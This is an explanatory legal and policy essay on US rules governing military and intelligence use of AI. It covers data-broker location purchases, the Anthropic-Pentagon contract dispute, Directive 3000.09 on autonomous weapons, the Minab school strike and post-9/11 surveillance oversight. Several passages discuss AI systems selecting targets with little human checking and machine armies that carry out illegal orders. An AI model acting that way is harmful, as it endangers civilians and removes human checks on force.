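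Resch describes how companies build such a database. An app asks for a phone's location, perhaps to show the weather. Brokers pay the app's developer to include code that sends them the location, sometimes even when the app is closed. Brokers also take part in automated auctions for advertising space. Each auction can send a phone's advertising ID and coordinates to many bidders, and even losing bidders can keep the data. Other companies combine these streams and sell the result. Venntel, a supplier to several federal agencies, has advertised data from hundreds of millions of devices and billions of location signals a day.

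The Stored Communications Act of 1986 helps explain why agencies buy data from brokers. The Act generally forbids phone and internet providers to give customer records to the government without legal process. It is far less strict about what they give to other private parties, and it does not cover most brokers. According to *End-Running Warrants*, a Yale Law & Policy Review article, warrantless purchases therefore break no statute.

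Immigration and border agencies have been prominent buyers, but the Pentagon has bought data too. *Intelligence Analysts Use US Smartphone Location Data Without Warrants, Memo Says*, a New York Times report, described a memo the Defense Intelligence Agency sent to Senator Ron Wyden. According to the memo, the agency's analysts had searched a commercial database for Americans' movements in five investigations over two and a half years. That small number suggests the agency had some internal discipline, but people ran those searches before an AI model could process the whole database.

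The most detailed official account of the practice is ODNI (2022), a report that outside advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies. The advisers finished it in January 2022, and the office released a declassified version in June 2023. They found that bought data was clearly valuable for intelligence and that foreign governments could buy it too. Agencies regulated it less strictly than other information, mainly because it was public. The advisers thought this reasoning no longer held, writing that "PAI [publicly available information] is no longer a good proxy for non-sensitive information."

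Location data is one example. Police generally need a warrant to get one person's long-term movements from a phone company, but companies openly sell the same kind of data on millions of Americans. Sellers often remove the names, but an agency can frequently restore them by combining the data with other data it has bought, because where a phone spends its nights and weekdays can reveal its owner's home and workplace.

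The advisers did not call for a ban, writing that agencies "cannot willingly blind" themselves to such data (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). But they warned that even with proper controls, the data could increase the government's power to levels that "may exceed our constitutional traditions", as CBS News reported. They recommended that agencies catalog what they buy, set standards for acquiring and using it, and write more precise protections for sensitive data. The intelligence agencies needed a catalog because they did not fully know what they held, after earlier attempts to trace the purchases through procurement records had failed.

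The director's office responded in May 2024 with a policy framework for all the intelligence agencies, including the Pentagon's. In its accompanying statement, ODNI (2024) acknowledged that data that seems harmless by itself can raise serious privacy concerns when agencies combine it using "increasingly sophisticated analytic tools". Under the framework, agencies are to check where data comes from and apply extra safeguards to sensitive datasets, such as limits on who can search them. Data counts as sensitive if, for example, it reveals how Americans exercise their rights of speech and assembly or helps predict what they will do.

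That definition fits the AI problem well. But the framework regulates purchases without prohibiting them, requires no court order, and is executive policy, so a later director can withdraw it.

Whether the Constitution already restricts buying is a separate matter. No court appears to have squarely decided it, according to Resch. Kerr, in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment*, argued in 2021 that agencies may buy location records without a warrant, in three steps:

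1. An undercover detective who buys a magazine in a shop has not searched or seized anything, because the owner sold it willingly.
2. When two people share control of something, either can usually let the police look at it, even if the other would object.
3. A company controls the records it creates, so it can sell them to the government even if its customers have privacy rights in them. Each broker that later buys the records can do the same.

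Kerr left aside the contents of communications, such as the text of an email. He accepted that courts might have to change the rule if buying data became a routine substitute for warrants, but he saw no evidence that this had happened.

Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, disagrees and argues that the Constitution protects much of the data agencies buy. *Chatrie* has since strengthened his argument. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that if people have not truly shared their location with a company, it makes little sense for their rights to depend on whether the government paid for the data. They acknowledge that the Court did not decide this, and they expect agencies to keep finding arguments like Immigration and Customs Enforcement's claim that data tied to an advertising ID rather than a phone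 number raises no Fourth Amendment issue.

*Chatrie* weakens Kerr's third step but does not refute it. Kerr was writing about records that a company makes for itself and that customers never see. Kagan compared Location History to emails and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them, and a company's power to consent to a search of such records is more doubtful. Broker data falls between the two, because people don't use a weather app's stored coordinates as a personal record, but hardly anyone knowingly gave them to a broker.

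Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, might also be hard to win in a broker case. He treated Location History as Chatrie's property partly because Google's terms promised to protect it from unauthorized disclosure, but an app's terms may permit the sale of location data. The Court seems more likely than not to restrict government purchases of phone location data eventually, though probably not soon, because secrecy makes the purchases difficult to challenge, as Laperruque and Ringrose point out. AI models could also make Kerr's own exception more likely to apply, because they make a purchased database much more useful as a substitute for surveillance.

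### Bulk data in the negotiations

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over this gap in the law. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group, Anthropic asked for a contract clause prohibiting the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. The clause would have covered data from brokers, because intelligence agencies define such data as "publicly available".

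Anthropic based its position on Amodei's argument about purchased records. The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance was already illegal and offered to acknowledge the existing surveillance laws in the contract. That acknowledgment would have offered some protection against wiretaps but little against the purchase of data, which those laws barely restrict.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the dispute was "about personalities and politics much more than real policy disagreements". He may be right about autonomous weapons, but the disagreement over purchased data was about a specific practice that the law mostly permits.

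The Pentagon could still have had good reasons to refuse. Bulk public information includes news archives and social media posts, which analysts use every day to study foreign events, and many of these collections include information about Americans. A clause against all bulk collection would be much broader than one against building profiles of Americans. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Axios that it was "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its tools within the law, but that the lack of clear and current rules breeds distrust.

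### A worked example

Suppose a defense intelligence agency buys a year of location, purchase and browsing records on 50 million US residents, then uses a model to rank those residents by how likely they are to join a protest. The legal position differs between buying the records and ranking the people.

| Step | Likely legal position | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking on the task | Forbidden by executive policy, unless the agency has a genuine foreign intelligence or security reason | The president; the Pentagon with the attorney general |
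| Buying the location records | Unsettled | The courts; Congress |
| Buying the purchase and browsing records | Probably lawful for purchases, less certain for browsing | The courts; Congress |
| Linking the records to names and storing them | Lawful for a proper mission, with public notice and safeguards | Congress for the notice; the executive for most safeguards |
| Ranking people by likelihood of protest | Probably unlawful under the Privacy Act; unsettled under the First Amendment | Congress; the courts |
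| Punishing people for a high rank | Unlawful | Only a constitutional amendment or a change of course by the courts |

Predicting domestic protests is not foreign intelligence, so an honest reading of the executive order and the manual rules out the project. But the manual forbids collection only when its *sole* purpose is to monitor protected activity, so an agency could claim it was also protecting military bases or looking for foreign influence. Something similar happened between 2003 and 2007, when TALON, a Pentagon database of possible threats, took in reports on peaceful antiwar meetings. An analyst who ignores the rule may face discipline or an inspector general's investigation, but the order gives citizens no right to sue.

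**Buying the data.** A year of location records for 50 million people would contain about 13 trillion positions if the records were as dense as Google's. In *Chatrie*, two hours of one man's movements were enough for a search. It would be strange if this much larger set were not, but Kerr's consent argument applies equally to large and small sales. Purchase records look like the bank records in *Miller*, which is still good law. Browsing records are harder to classify because a web address can reveal what someone searched for or read, which brings it close to the contents of a communication.

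**Linking and storing.** To rank people, the agency has to connect phones, cards and browsers to individuals. Once staff can look up those individuals, the Privacy Act requires a public notice. Keeping the database secret would break the law, but a vague notice might satisfy the Act. The manual and the 2024 framework would also require the agency to justify holding such a large and sensitive collection of data on Americans.

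Courts usually don't treat analyzing data that the government lawfully holds as a new search, but that has begun to change. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that searching Section 702 data for information about an American can raise a Fourth Amendment issue separate from the original collection. A trial judge in the same case later found that the FBI should have obtained a warrant for such searches. Neither ruling concerned purchased data or an AI model that reads every file.

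The Privacy Act is the stronger obstacle. A record that someone attended three marches last year describes how that person exercised First Amendment rights, and a defense intelligence agency would struggle to show that the file falls under the Act's exception for law enforcement. The model might also work without any record of past protests, using bus tickets, bookshop visits and friends' movements to estimate how likely someone is to attend one. The agency could then argue that a prediction does not describe how anyone exercises a right. This argument is weak, since the score is meant to predict how a person will use the right to assemble, but no court seems to have ruled on such a score.

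The First Amendment would be difficult to enforce at this stage. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to the Army's surveillance of protesters, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the plaintiffs could not sue merely because the surveillance discouraged them from speaking. A person on the agency's list would have the same problem today, and would first have to learn that the list existed. The Privacy Act allows lawsuits, but to win damages a person must show an intentional or willful violation and, since a 2012 ruling, a financial loss.

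The law is much clearer once officials act on the ranking and someone suffers a consequence. Officials may not detain, fire or investigate people in retaliation for peaceful protest, and troops who arrested protesters would probably also violate the Posse Comitatus Act. Quietly giving the list to the police is a harder case. The military may share what it learns in its normal operations, but that would not include a list it compiled for the police.

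So the defenders of existing law are mostly right about this example. The ranking would break at least one statute and several Pentagon rules, even though the agency might lawfully buy much of the underlying data. Their argument is weaker if the agency instead asks the model to find residents whose travel and spending resemble those of known foreign agents. That is a counterintelligence purpose, which the executive order and the manual allow. The model would still analyze a year of private data on all 50 million people, nearly all of them irrelevant to the search, and hardly any statute would prevent this.

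The answer changes again if the buyer is the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. Both have domestic missions, and the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to them. They could also claim the Privacy Act's law enforcement exception if they tied the ranking to an investigation of possible violence. The First Amendment would still limit what they did with the results, but one could no longer argue that domestic surveillance is not the agency's job.

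## The rules on autonomous weapons

No statute stops the government from buying data, but the law of armed conflict covers every attack, so some law applies to any use of an AI model in combat. The rules specific to autonomous weapons, however, are nearly all Pentagon policy, and in June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite them.

### What binding law requires

The law of armed conflict comes from treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and from customary rules that bind all states. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to check the target and keep civilian harm low. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

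Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review the legality of new weapons before using them. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a similar review.

None of these rules mentions a human approving each attack. In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues accept that the law does not explicitly ban autonomous weapons, but argue that it presupposes human judgment. Software may recognize a tank, but proportionality requires weighing lives against military advantage, and there is no formula for that. Distinction is also hard when enemy fighters wear no uniform and an attacker has to judge them by their behavior. Dorsey and colleagues think that if no person evaluates the situation when the weapon fires, complying with the law becomes "exceedingly difficult if not impossible".

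The opposing view is that these duties fall on commanders, who can meet them in advance. A commander might release a weapon that attacks only warships, for one hour, in a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic. Nobody would approve each shot, but the commander would already have judged the risk to civilians. The US government went further in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, arguing that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. The case for relying on a commander's advance judgment is convincing at sea, where little changes in an hour, but much less convincing in a city.

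Enforcement is weak in either setting. A US federal statute criminalizes the gravest war crimes, but it mostly punishes intentional acts, so it would seldom apply to a malfunction.

### Directive 3000.09

US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, though the Congressional Research Service notes that news reports often claim it does. The policy also does not require a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 update, says the phrase never appeared in the Pentagon's policy.

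The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) instead sorts weapons by what the operator does.

| Category | What the operator does | Example | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | No |
| Autonomous, with supervision | Can stop the weapon, which selects its own targets | A ship's automatic missile defense | Yes, except for some defenses against objects such as missiles and drones |
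| Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon | A drone sent to find and destroy tanks | Yes, except for non-lethal means such as jamming equipment |

A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. So a soldier who sends a drone against the four tanks on a ridge has selected the targets. If the soldier instead sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model in the valley, the drone selects the targets and counts as autonomous.

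The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or mines. It would not apply to a model that planned and carried out a cyberattack on a power grid without human approval, however much damage the attack caused.

All covered weapons must meet the directive's undefined standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires people to make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. The soldier who sent the drone into the valley may therefore have met the standard. The government has a fair reason for keeping "appropriate" flexible, because a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a town need different levels of human judgment. But outsiders can rarely show that the Pentagon has breached such a loose standard.

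The testing rules are more concrete. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to fool it. It must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Engineers must test it again after changes to its software, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology.

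A frontier model would have trouble meeting several of these requirements. Even its developers cannot fully explain its outputs, and each new version behaves somewhat differently. Retesting takes time, but Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. However, the directive requires only that the Pentagon reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the Pentagon decides what is acceptable.

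In addition to the testing requirements, three senior officials must approve the weapon at each of two stages. One of the officials who approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary can waive this approval for urgent military need, but the testing rules and the law of war still apply.

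There is little public record of the review being used. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Either no program had met the criteria or the department had waived the review. Breaking Defense (2023) could not establish whether any weapon had gone through it since.

### A policy under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text may already be out of date.

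Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), could make the new text stricter or looser. It calls for reliable and controllable AI systems, but also for agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

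Congress cannot veto the revision, but the defense act for fiscal 2026 now requires that it be notified of any waiver of the senior review. No federal statute appears to limit how autonomous a weapon may be. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls this a "policy vacuum" in *A policy gap is threatening the Pentagon’s AI innovation pipeline*.

Congress may change that. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons, while the House committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive.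 Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

Until Congress acts, an any-lawful-use clause leaves the Pentagon free to loosen the specific rules on autonomy during the contract. OpenAI's contract cites the directive by its 2023 date, so that version could still apply to the contract if the directive changes.

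### The reliability argument

Anthropic's main argument was about engineering rather than the Pentagon's control over its own weapons rules. Amodei wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable.

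So this red line may be temporary. Amodei was describing the models of February 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. Each generation needs a fresh assessment, and a contract that simply bans the use does not provide one.

Existing rules also cover much of his concern. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is unlawful to use among civilians, and it should fail the directive's tests. Both sides would keep a model out of weapons if they agreed it was unreliable, but they dispute who makes that judgment. Anthropic knows more about how its model fails, and the Pentagon knows more about the battlefield.

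Reliability also depends on the setting. Suppose a model classifies vehicles as military or civilian and is right 99% of the time for both kinds. In a city with 100,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, it would flag 99 military vehicles and 999 civilian ones, so 91% of its targets would be civilian. At a remote enemy base with 95 military vehicles and five civilian ones, the same model would flag about 94 military vehicles and probably no civilian ones.

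This favors the directive's method of judging each weapon in the conditions it will face. A contract term that bans every fully autonomous use applies equally to the city and the base. But the directive's method protects civilians only if the Pentagon tests honestly and acts on bad results, and outsiders cannot easily check either.

Some critics think Anthropic asked for too little. Dorsey and colleagues argue that by basing its objection on reliability, the company allowed for the use of autonomous weapons once the technology improves, and drew attention away from whether machines should choose human targets at all.

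Astral Codex Ten gives another reason to keep people involved. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as to shoot protesters or help in a coup, and leaders have to take that into account. An army of machines that always obeyed would remove this check. Better models make the problem worse, because they make weapons more reliable at carrying out illegal orders too. Amodei came close to this argument when he wrote that autonomous weapons could not be trusted to show the critical judgment of professional troops.

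The point about soldiers resembles the lag argument about surveillance. The law already forbids troops to fire on peaceful protesters, but its protection has depended partly on armies being made up of people, and no statute requires them to stay that way.

### Does the red line cover anything real?

Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal publication Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but doubted that this red line had any practical effect. Wittes (2026) wrote in *The Situation* that the military does not currently use fully autonomous weapons without humans in the loop, and that such weapons might not pass legal review. Anthropic was also willing to help with research. If the company objected only to powering deployed weapons, and the Pentagon had none that it wanted Claude to power, the two sides might be fighting over a "null-set of real-world cases". Wittes suspected that they were,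 at least for the moment.

Whether Wittes is right depends on how "autonomous" is defined. The directive's definition includes supervised missile defenses, which the Navy has had for decades. Those defenses run on purpose-built software, though, so his claim holds better for Claude than for weapons in general.

It may not hold for long. Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A two-year contract signed in 2026 would still be running then. A limit is also easier to agree on before anyone depends on the forbidden use.

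Wittes's point counts against the Pentagon as much as against Anthropic. If the red line covered nothing, accepting it would not have constrained the military in practice. Michael evidently thought it covered something, because he had already described cases in which a human would be too slow.

### Cases where humans are too slow

Ship defense is the easiest case. An incoming missile is plainly a military target, and a crew may have only seconds to respond. The directive exempts such a system from senior review if an operator supervises it and it attacks objects rather than people. Astral Codex Ten, otherwise critical of the Pentagon's rules, calls some of these defenses clearly appropriate. Keeping a human in charge of each shot doesn't guarantee a better result. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people.

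In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, Michael asked how the military should stop a swarm of drones at a base if people cannot react in time. The directive's exemption also covers this case if people are stationed at the base and an operator can intervene. The drones carry no crew, so the main danger is to people below or nearby.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's red line would allow Claude to run that defense. In its lawsuit, the company described its policy as banning "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight". A supervised system that shoots at drones seems to have human oversight and not be meant to kill. But Wittes pointed out that falling debris regularly kills people, and he asked Anthropic to say more clearly what it would allow.

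Michael's other example was a hypersonic missile launched from China, with 90 seconds to shoot it down. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 150 km in 90 seconds. The 90 seconds are therefore more likely to be the last part of a flight from China to the United States than the whole flight, and commanders would probably have some time before that to decide whether to switch on an automatic defense.

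The directive would allow such a defense. If it protected a staffed base and an operator could stop it, it would probably be exempt from senior review. A system protecting a whole country would be harder to describe as "local defense" and would probably need approval, but officials would give that approval long before any launch. Existing policy therefore works in Michael's example, which is a better argument against a contract that bans all fully autonomous weapons without an exception for missile defense. A large language model would be an odd choice, though, for a task that must be finished within seconds.

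### A drone steered from the cloud

Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI model in a distant data center can steer a drone over a data link, much as a remote human pilot does. So running a model only in the cloud does not by itself keep it out of autonomous weapons.

The directive handles this case fairly well because its rules depend on who selects the target, not on where the software runs. If the model picks a target and fires, the weapon is autonomous and needs senior review. The directive defines an operator as "a person", so the Pentagon could not classify the drone as semi-autonomous by calling the model its operator. The exemptions for local defense would not cover a drone hunting for people.

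An enemy can also jam the link between a drone and its model. If a weapon can't carry out an attack as intended, the directive requires it to break off or ask its operator, so a drone that lost contact with its model would have to stop.

### Models that only propose targets

The directive's senior review and Anthropic's red line do little to restrict a model that suggests targets for a person to approve. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if software finds and ranks possible targets, as long as the operator selects the targets. Software that only analyzes intelligence may not count as part of a weapon.

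Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that Anthropic's limit might not cover these tools, although they too can weaken human judgment about the use of force. International negotiators have given such tools far less attention than they have given autonomous weapons.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Maven, a targeting system run by Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

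The cause of the school strike remains uncertain. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Claude's role is even less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used the model in the strikes of 28 February, as Dorsey and colleagues note. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude played any part in the Minab strike, and that a human makes the final decision.

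A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that speed alone does not show that nobody checked them carefully. At half an hour per target, the review would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. Staff may also have prepared many of the target files before the war.

How well the reviewers checked matters more. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. If reviewers catch nine out of ten mistakes, two bad strikes go ahead, and if they catch only half, ten do. Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of mistakes as the software improves, because people who see mostly correct suggestions tend to stop questioning them.

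If the reports of outdated intelligence are accurate, the legal rule that mattered at Minab was the long-standing duty of precautions. It required the attackers to do everything feasible to check that the building was still a military target, whether or not they used AI. The law's requirements were still adequate, but it had no way to make busy staff comply before the strike or to make the Pentagon explain itself quickly afterward.

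CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring tools like Maven under the directive's testing rules and would do more about this problem than a ban on weapons that fire by themselves.

### The Geneva decision

International rules may eventually add to existing law. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

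The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so either country could block the result. Even a binding text would apply to the United States only if it joined. The decision therefore does not change what "any lawful use" permits today, and probably won't before late 2028. A two-year contract signed in 2026 would have ended by then.

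The negotiators' December 2025 draft described weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. It treated the weapon and its technological components as one system, so it would probably cover a drone steered from the cloud. It would not cover a program that proposes targets for a person to approve.

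## The case for relying on existing law

The rules on bought data and on autonomous weapons both have gaps. Emil Michael could admit this and still object to Anthropic's red lines, because much of his argument is about who should fill the gaps. In February 2026 he told reporters that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people follow them. According to Breaking Defense, he said "We've always complied" and that the Pentagon would not let a company add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

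At its strongest, the case has three premises:

1. Officials follow the law, and someone stops them when they don't.
2. In a democracy, elected bodies decide how the government uses its power, and companies do not.
3. Armed forces need tools that no supplier can withhold in the middle of an operation.

If officials reliably follow the law, a red line in a contract adds protection only where no law applies. Even a useful red line is a mistake if companies shouldn't be setting such limits or if the limits endanger soldiers.

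Michael told CBS News that the Pentagon wants to treat AI like any other technology, and that if it uses AI unlawfully, "that's on us". When the Pentagon alone is responsible, voters who dislike what the military does can tell whom to blame more easily than when a supplier has had a say.

His complaint about double standards is weaker. He told the news site Pirate Wires (2026) that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, yet Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from doing the same. But unlike Anthropic, the government can arrest people, which is why the Constitution limits what it may find out.

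### Who checks the officials

"You have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael told CBS News. American law also provides several checks, so his case doesn't rest on trust alone.

| Check | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary courts | Stop an unlawful practice | Need a plaintiff who can prove an injury |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Approve or refuse some surveillance in advance | Usually hears only the government, in secret |
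| Inspectors general | Investigate their own agencies, including secret programs | Can recommend changes but not order them |
| Congressional committees | Question officials, cut funding, change the law | Depend on officials to tell them about secret programs |
| Government and military lawyers | Advise officials before they act | Work for the branch they advise |

Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, review weapons and advise commanders on targets. A statute forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with their independent advice, but it does not protect their jobs. Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, a month after President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general. These offices still exist, but their current holders have reason to feel less secure.

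### Wiretapping without warrants

The years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 tested these checks severely. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, to conduct surveillance inside the United States without the court orders that FISA required. One part of the program intercepted international calls and emails when the NSA had reason to think one side belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. Another part collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days.

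The program's legal review was thin. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by five inspectors general, describes how Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the program on the day he first learned of it. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the opinions supporting it without his superior's knowledge, and he finished the first only after the program had begun.

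Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to order searches for national security. He did not mention a section of FISA that allows wiretaps without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war. That section suggests that Congress meant the rest of the statute to apply in wartime. He also left out *Youngstown* (1952), a leading Supreme Court case on how the Constitution divides power between the president and Congress.

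Most of the outside checks on the program hardly operated. Until January 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew of it. The NSA gave members of Congress and their staff 17 briefings before The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005, but Congress never voted on the program.

The executive branch's own lawyers eventually objected. After Yoo left in 2003, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin took over the review and found that his opinions did not accurately describe some of the activities. In March 2004 Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program in his place. Two White House officials went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature, but he refused. Bush renewed the program the next morning anyway, with only his White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, certifying it. Comey, Goldsmith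 and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. Six days later Bush agreed to change or stop the activities that the Justice Department considered illegal.

Defenders of existing law can fairly claim this as a success. Lawyers the president had appointed put the law above his wishes during a war and won within a week. But by then the activities had been running for more than two years, and the result depended on who happened to replace Yoo.

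Michael's claim that the Pentagon has "always complied" is therefore too strong, but it holds in a narrower sense. NSA staff seem to have followed the law as the Justice Department had explained it, although that explanation was wrong. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, told his staff to do exactly what Bush had authorized and "not one photon or electron more", and the agency's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse.

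### Who decides what "lawful" means

In a secret program, the executive branch's lawyers decide what is "lawful", at least until a court disagrees. Even Goldsmith, who doubted the program, advised Comey in March 2004 that Bush's view of the law bound the whole executive branch. Trump made this a general rule in a February 2025 executive order, which binds all executive branch employees to the president's and the attorney general's legal opinions in their official duties.

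Suppose a contract permits every lawful use, and the Justice Department then concludes in a secret opinion that the president may order a certain kind of surveillance despite a statute against it. Pentagon staff would treat that surveillance as lawful and so allowed by the contract. The AI company would probably never see the opinion.

Phone companies were once in a similar position. Gonzales told the inspectors general it was important that people at the cooperating companies knew the attorney general had approved the program. The companies were relying on the signature of Attorney General Ashcroft, who later wrote that he had misunderstood some of the activities when he signed. A contract that describes a forbidden use without referring to the law would at least keep its meaning when a secret opinion changes what officials consider legal.

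### Phone records under Section 215

In May 2006 the government began collecting phone records under orders from the surveillance court instead of the president. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an investigation. Under this authority, the NSA received daily records of nearly all calls that certain phone companies handled. The records included phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what people said.

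Analysts could search the database only for a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They could then look at everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone in contact with that second group. If each person is in contact with 40 others and none of the contacts overlap, three steps from one number would take in more than 65,000 people.

This program is a fairer test of existing law than Bush's wiretapping, because a court supervised it. The judges approved it in 2006 and renewed it 41 times. But they published no opinion explaining its legality until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's leaks exposed it. Congress also renewed Section 215 repeatedly, including in 2011, when the public did not know how the government was using it.

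Once outsiders could examine the program, its legal basis soon looked weak. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, gave Congress the conclusions of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that he chaired. The board found four problems:

- The records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them.
- If everyone's records are "relevant", the word no longer limits anything.
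- Companies had to supply new records every day, although the statute concerned records they already held.
- The statute let the FBI collect records, but not the NSA.

In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Any competent lawyer could have raised the board's objections in 2006 by comparing the statute with a description of the program, but hardly anyone outside the government had one. The board found no bad faith. Officials had stretched the ordinary word "relevant", and the judges who approved the program had let them, which should worry anyone relying on words such as "appropriate" in the rules on autonomous weapons.

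### Why people could not sue

Secrecy also kept these questions out of the ordinary courts. A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury that has happened or is about to happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), a U.S. Supreme Court case, lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers challenged Section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. Their work involved regular contact with people the government was likely to watch.

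The Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, because the injury was not "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito listed five things the plaintiffs could only guess:

1. Whether the government would target their contacts
2. Whether it would use Section 702 rather than another power
3. Whether the surveillance court would approve
4. Whether the interception would work
5. Whether it would pick up the plaintiffs' own messages

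Some plaintiffs had spent money on precautions, but the Court did not count that as an injury, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money out of fear.

Almost any injury looks doubtful if it depends on a chain of five steps. If each step is 90% likely, all five happen only 59% of the time. But someone with five contacts, each with an independent 59% chance of being intercepted, would have about a 99% chance of at least one interception. Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar point in dissent, without calculating probabilities. The government had already intercepted 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one plaintiff's client, and Breyer thought further interceptions were as likely as most future events.

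Alito answered that judges could still review the law in other ways. The surveillance court reviews the government's procedures, prosecutors must tell defendants when they use evidence from the program, and phone and internet companies can challenge orders to help. But when he wrote this, prosecutors had not yet given any defendant such a notice. They first did so in October 2013, five years after Congress passed the law.

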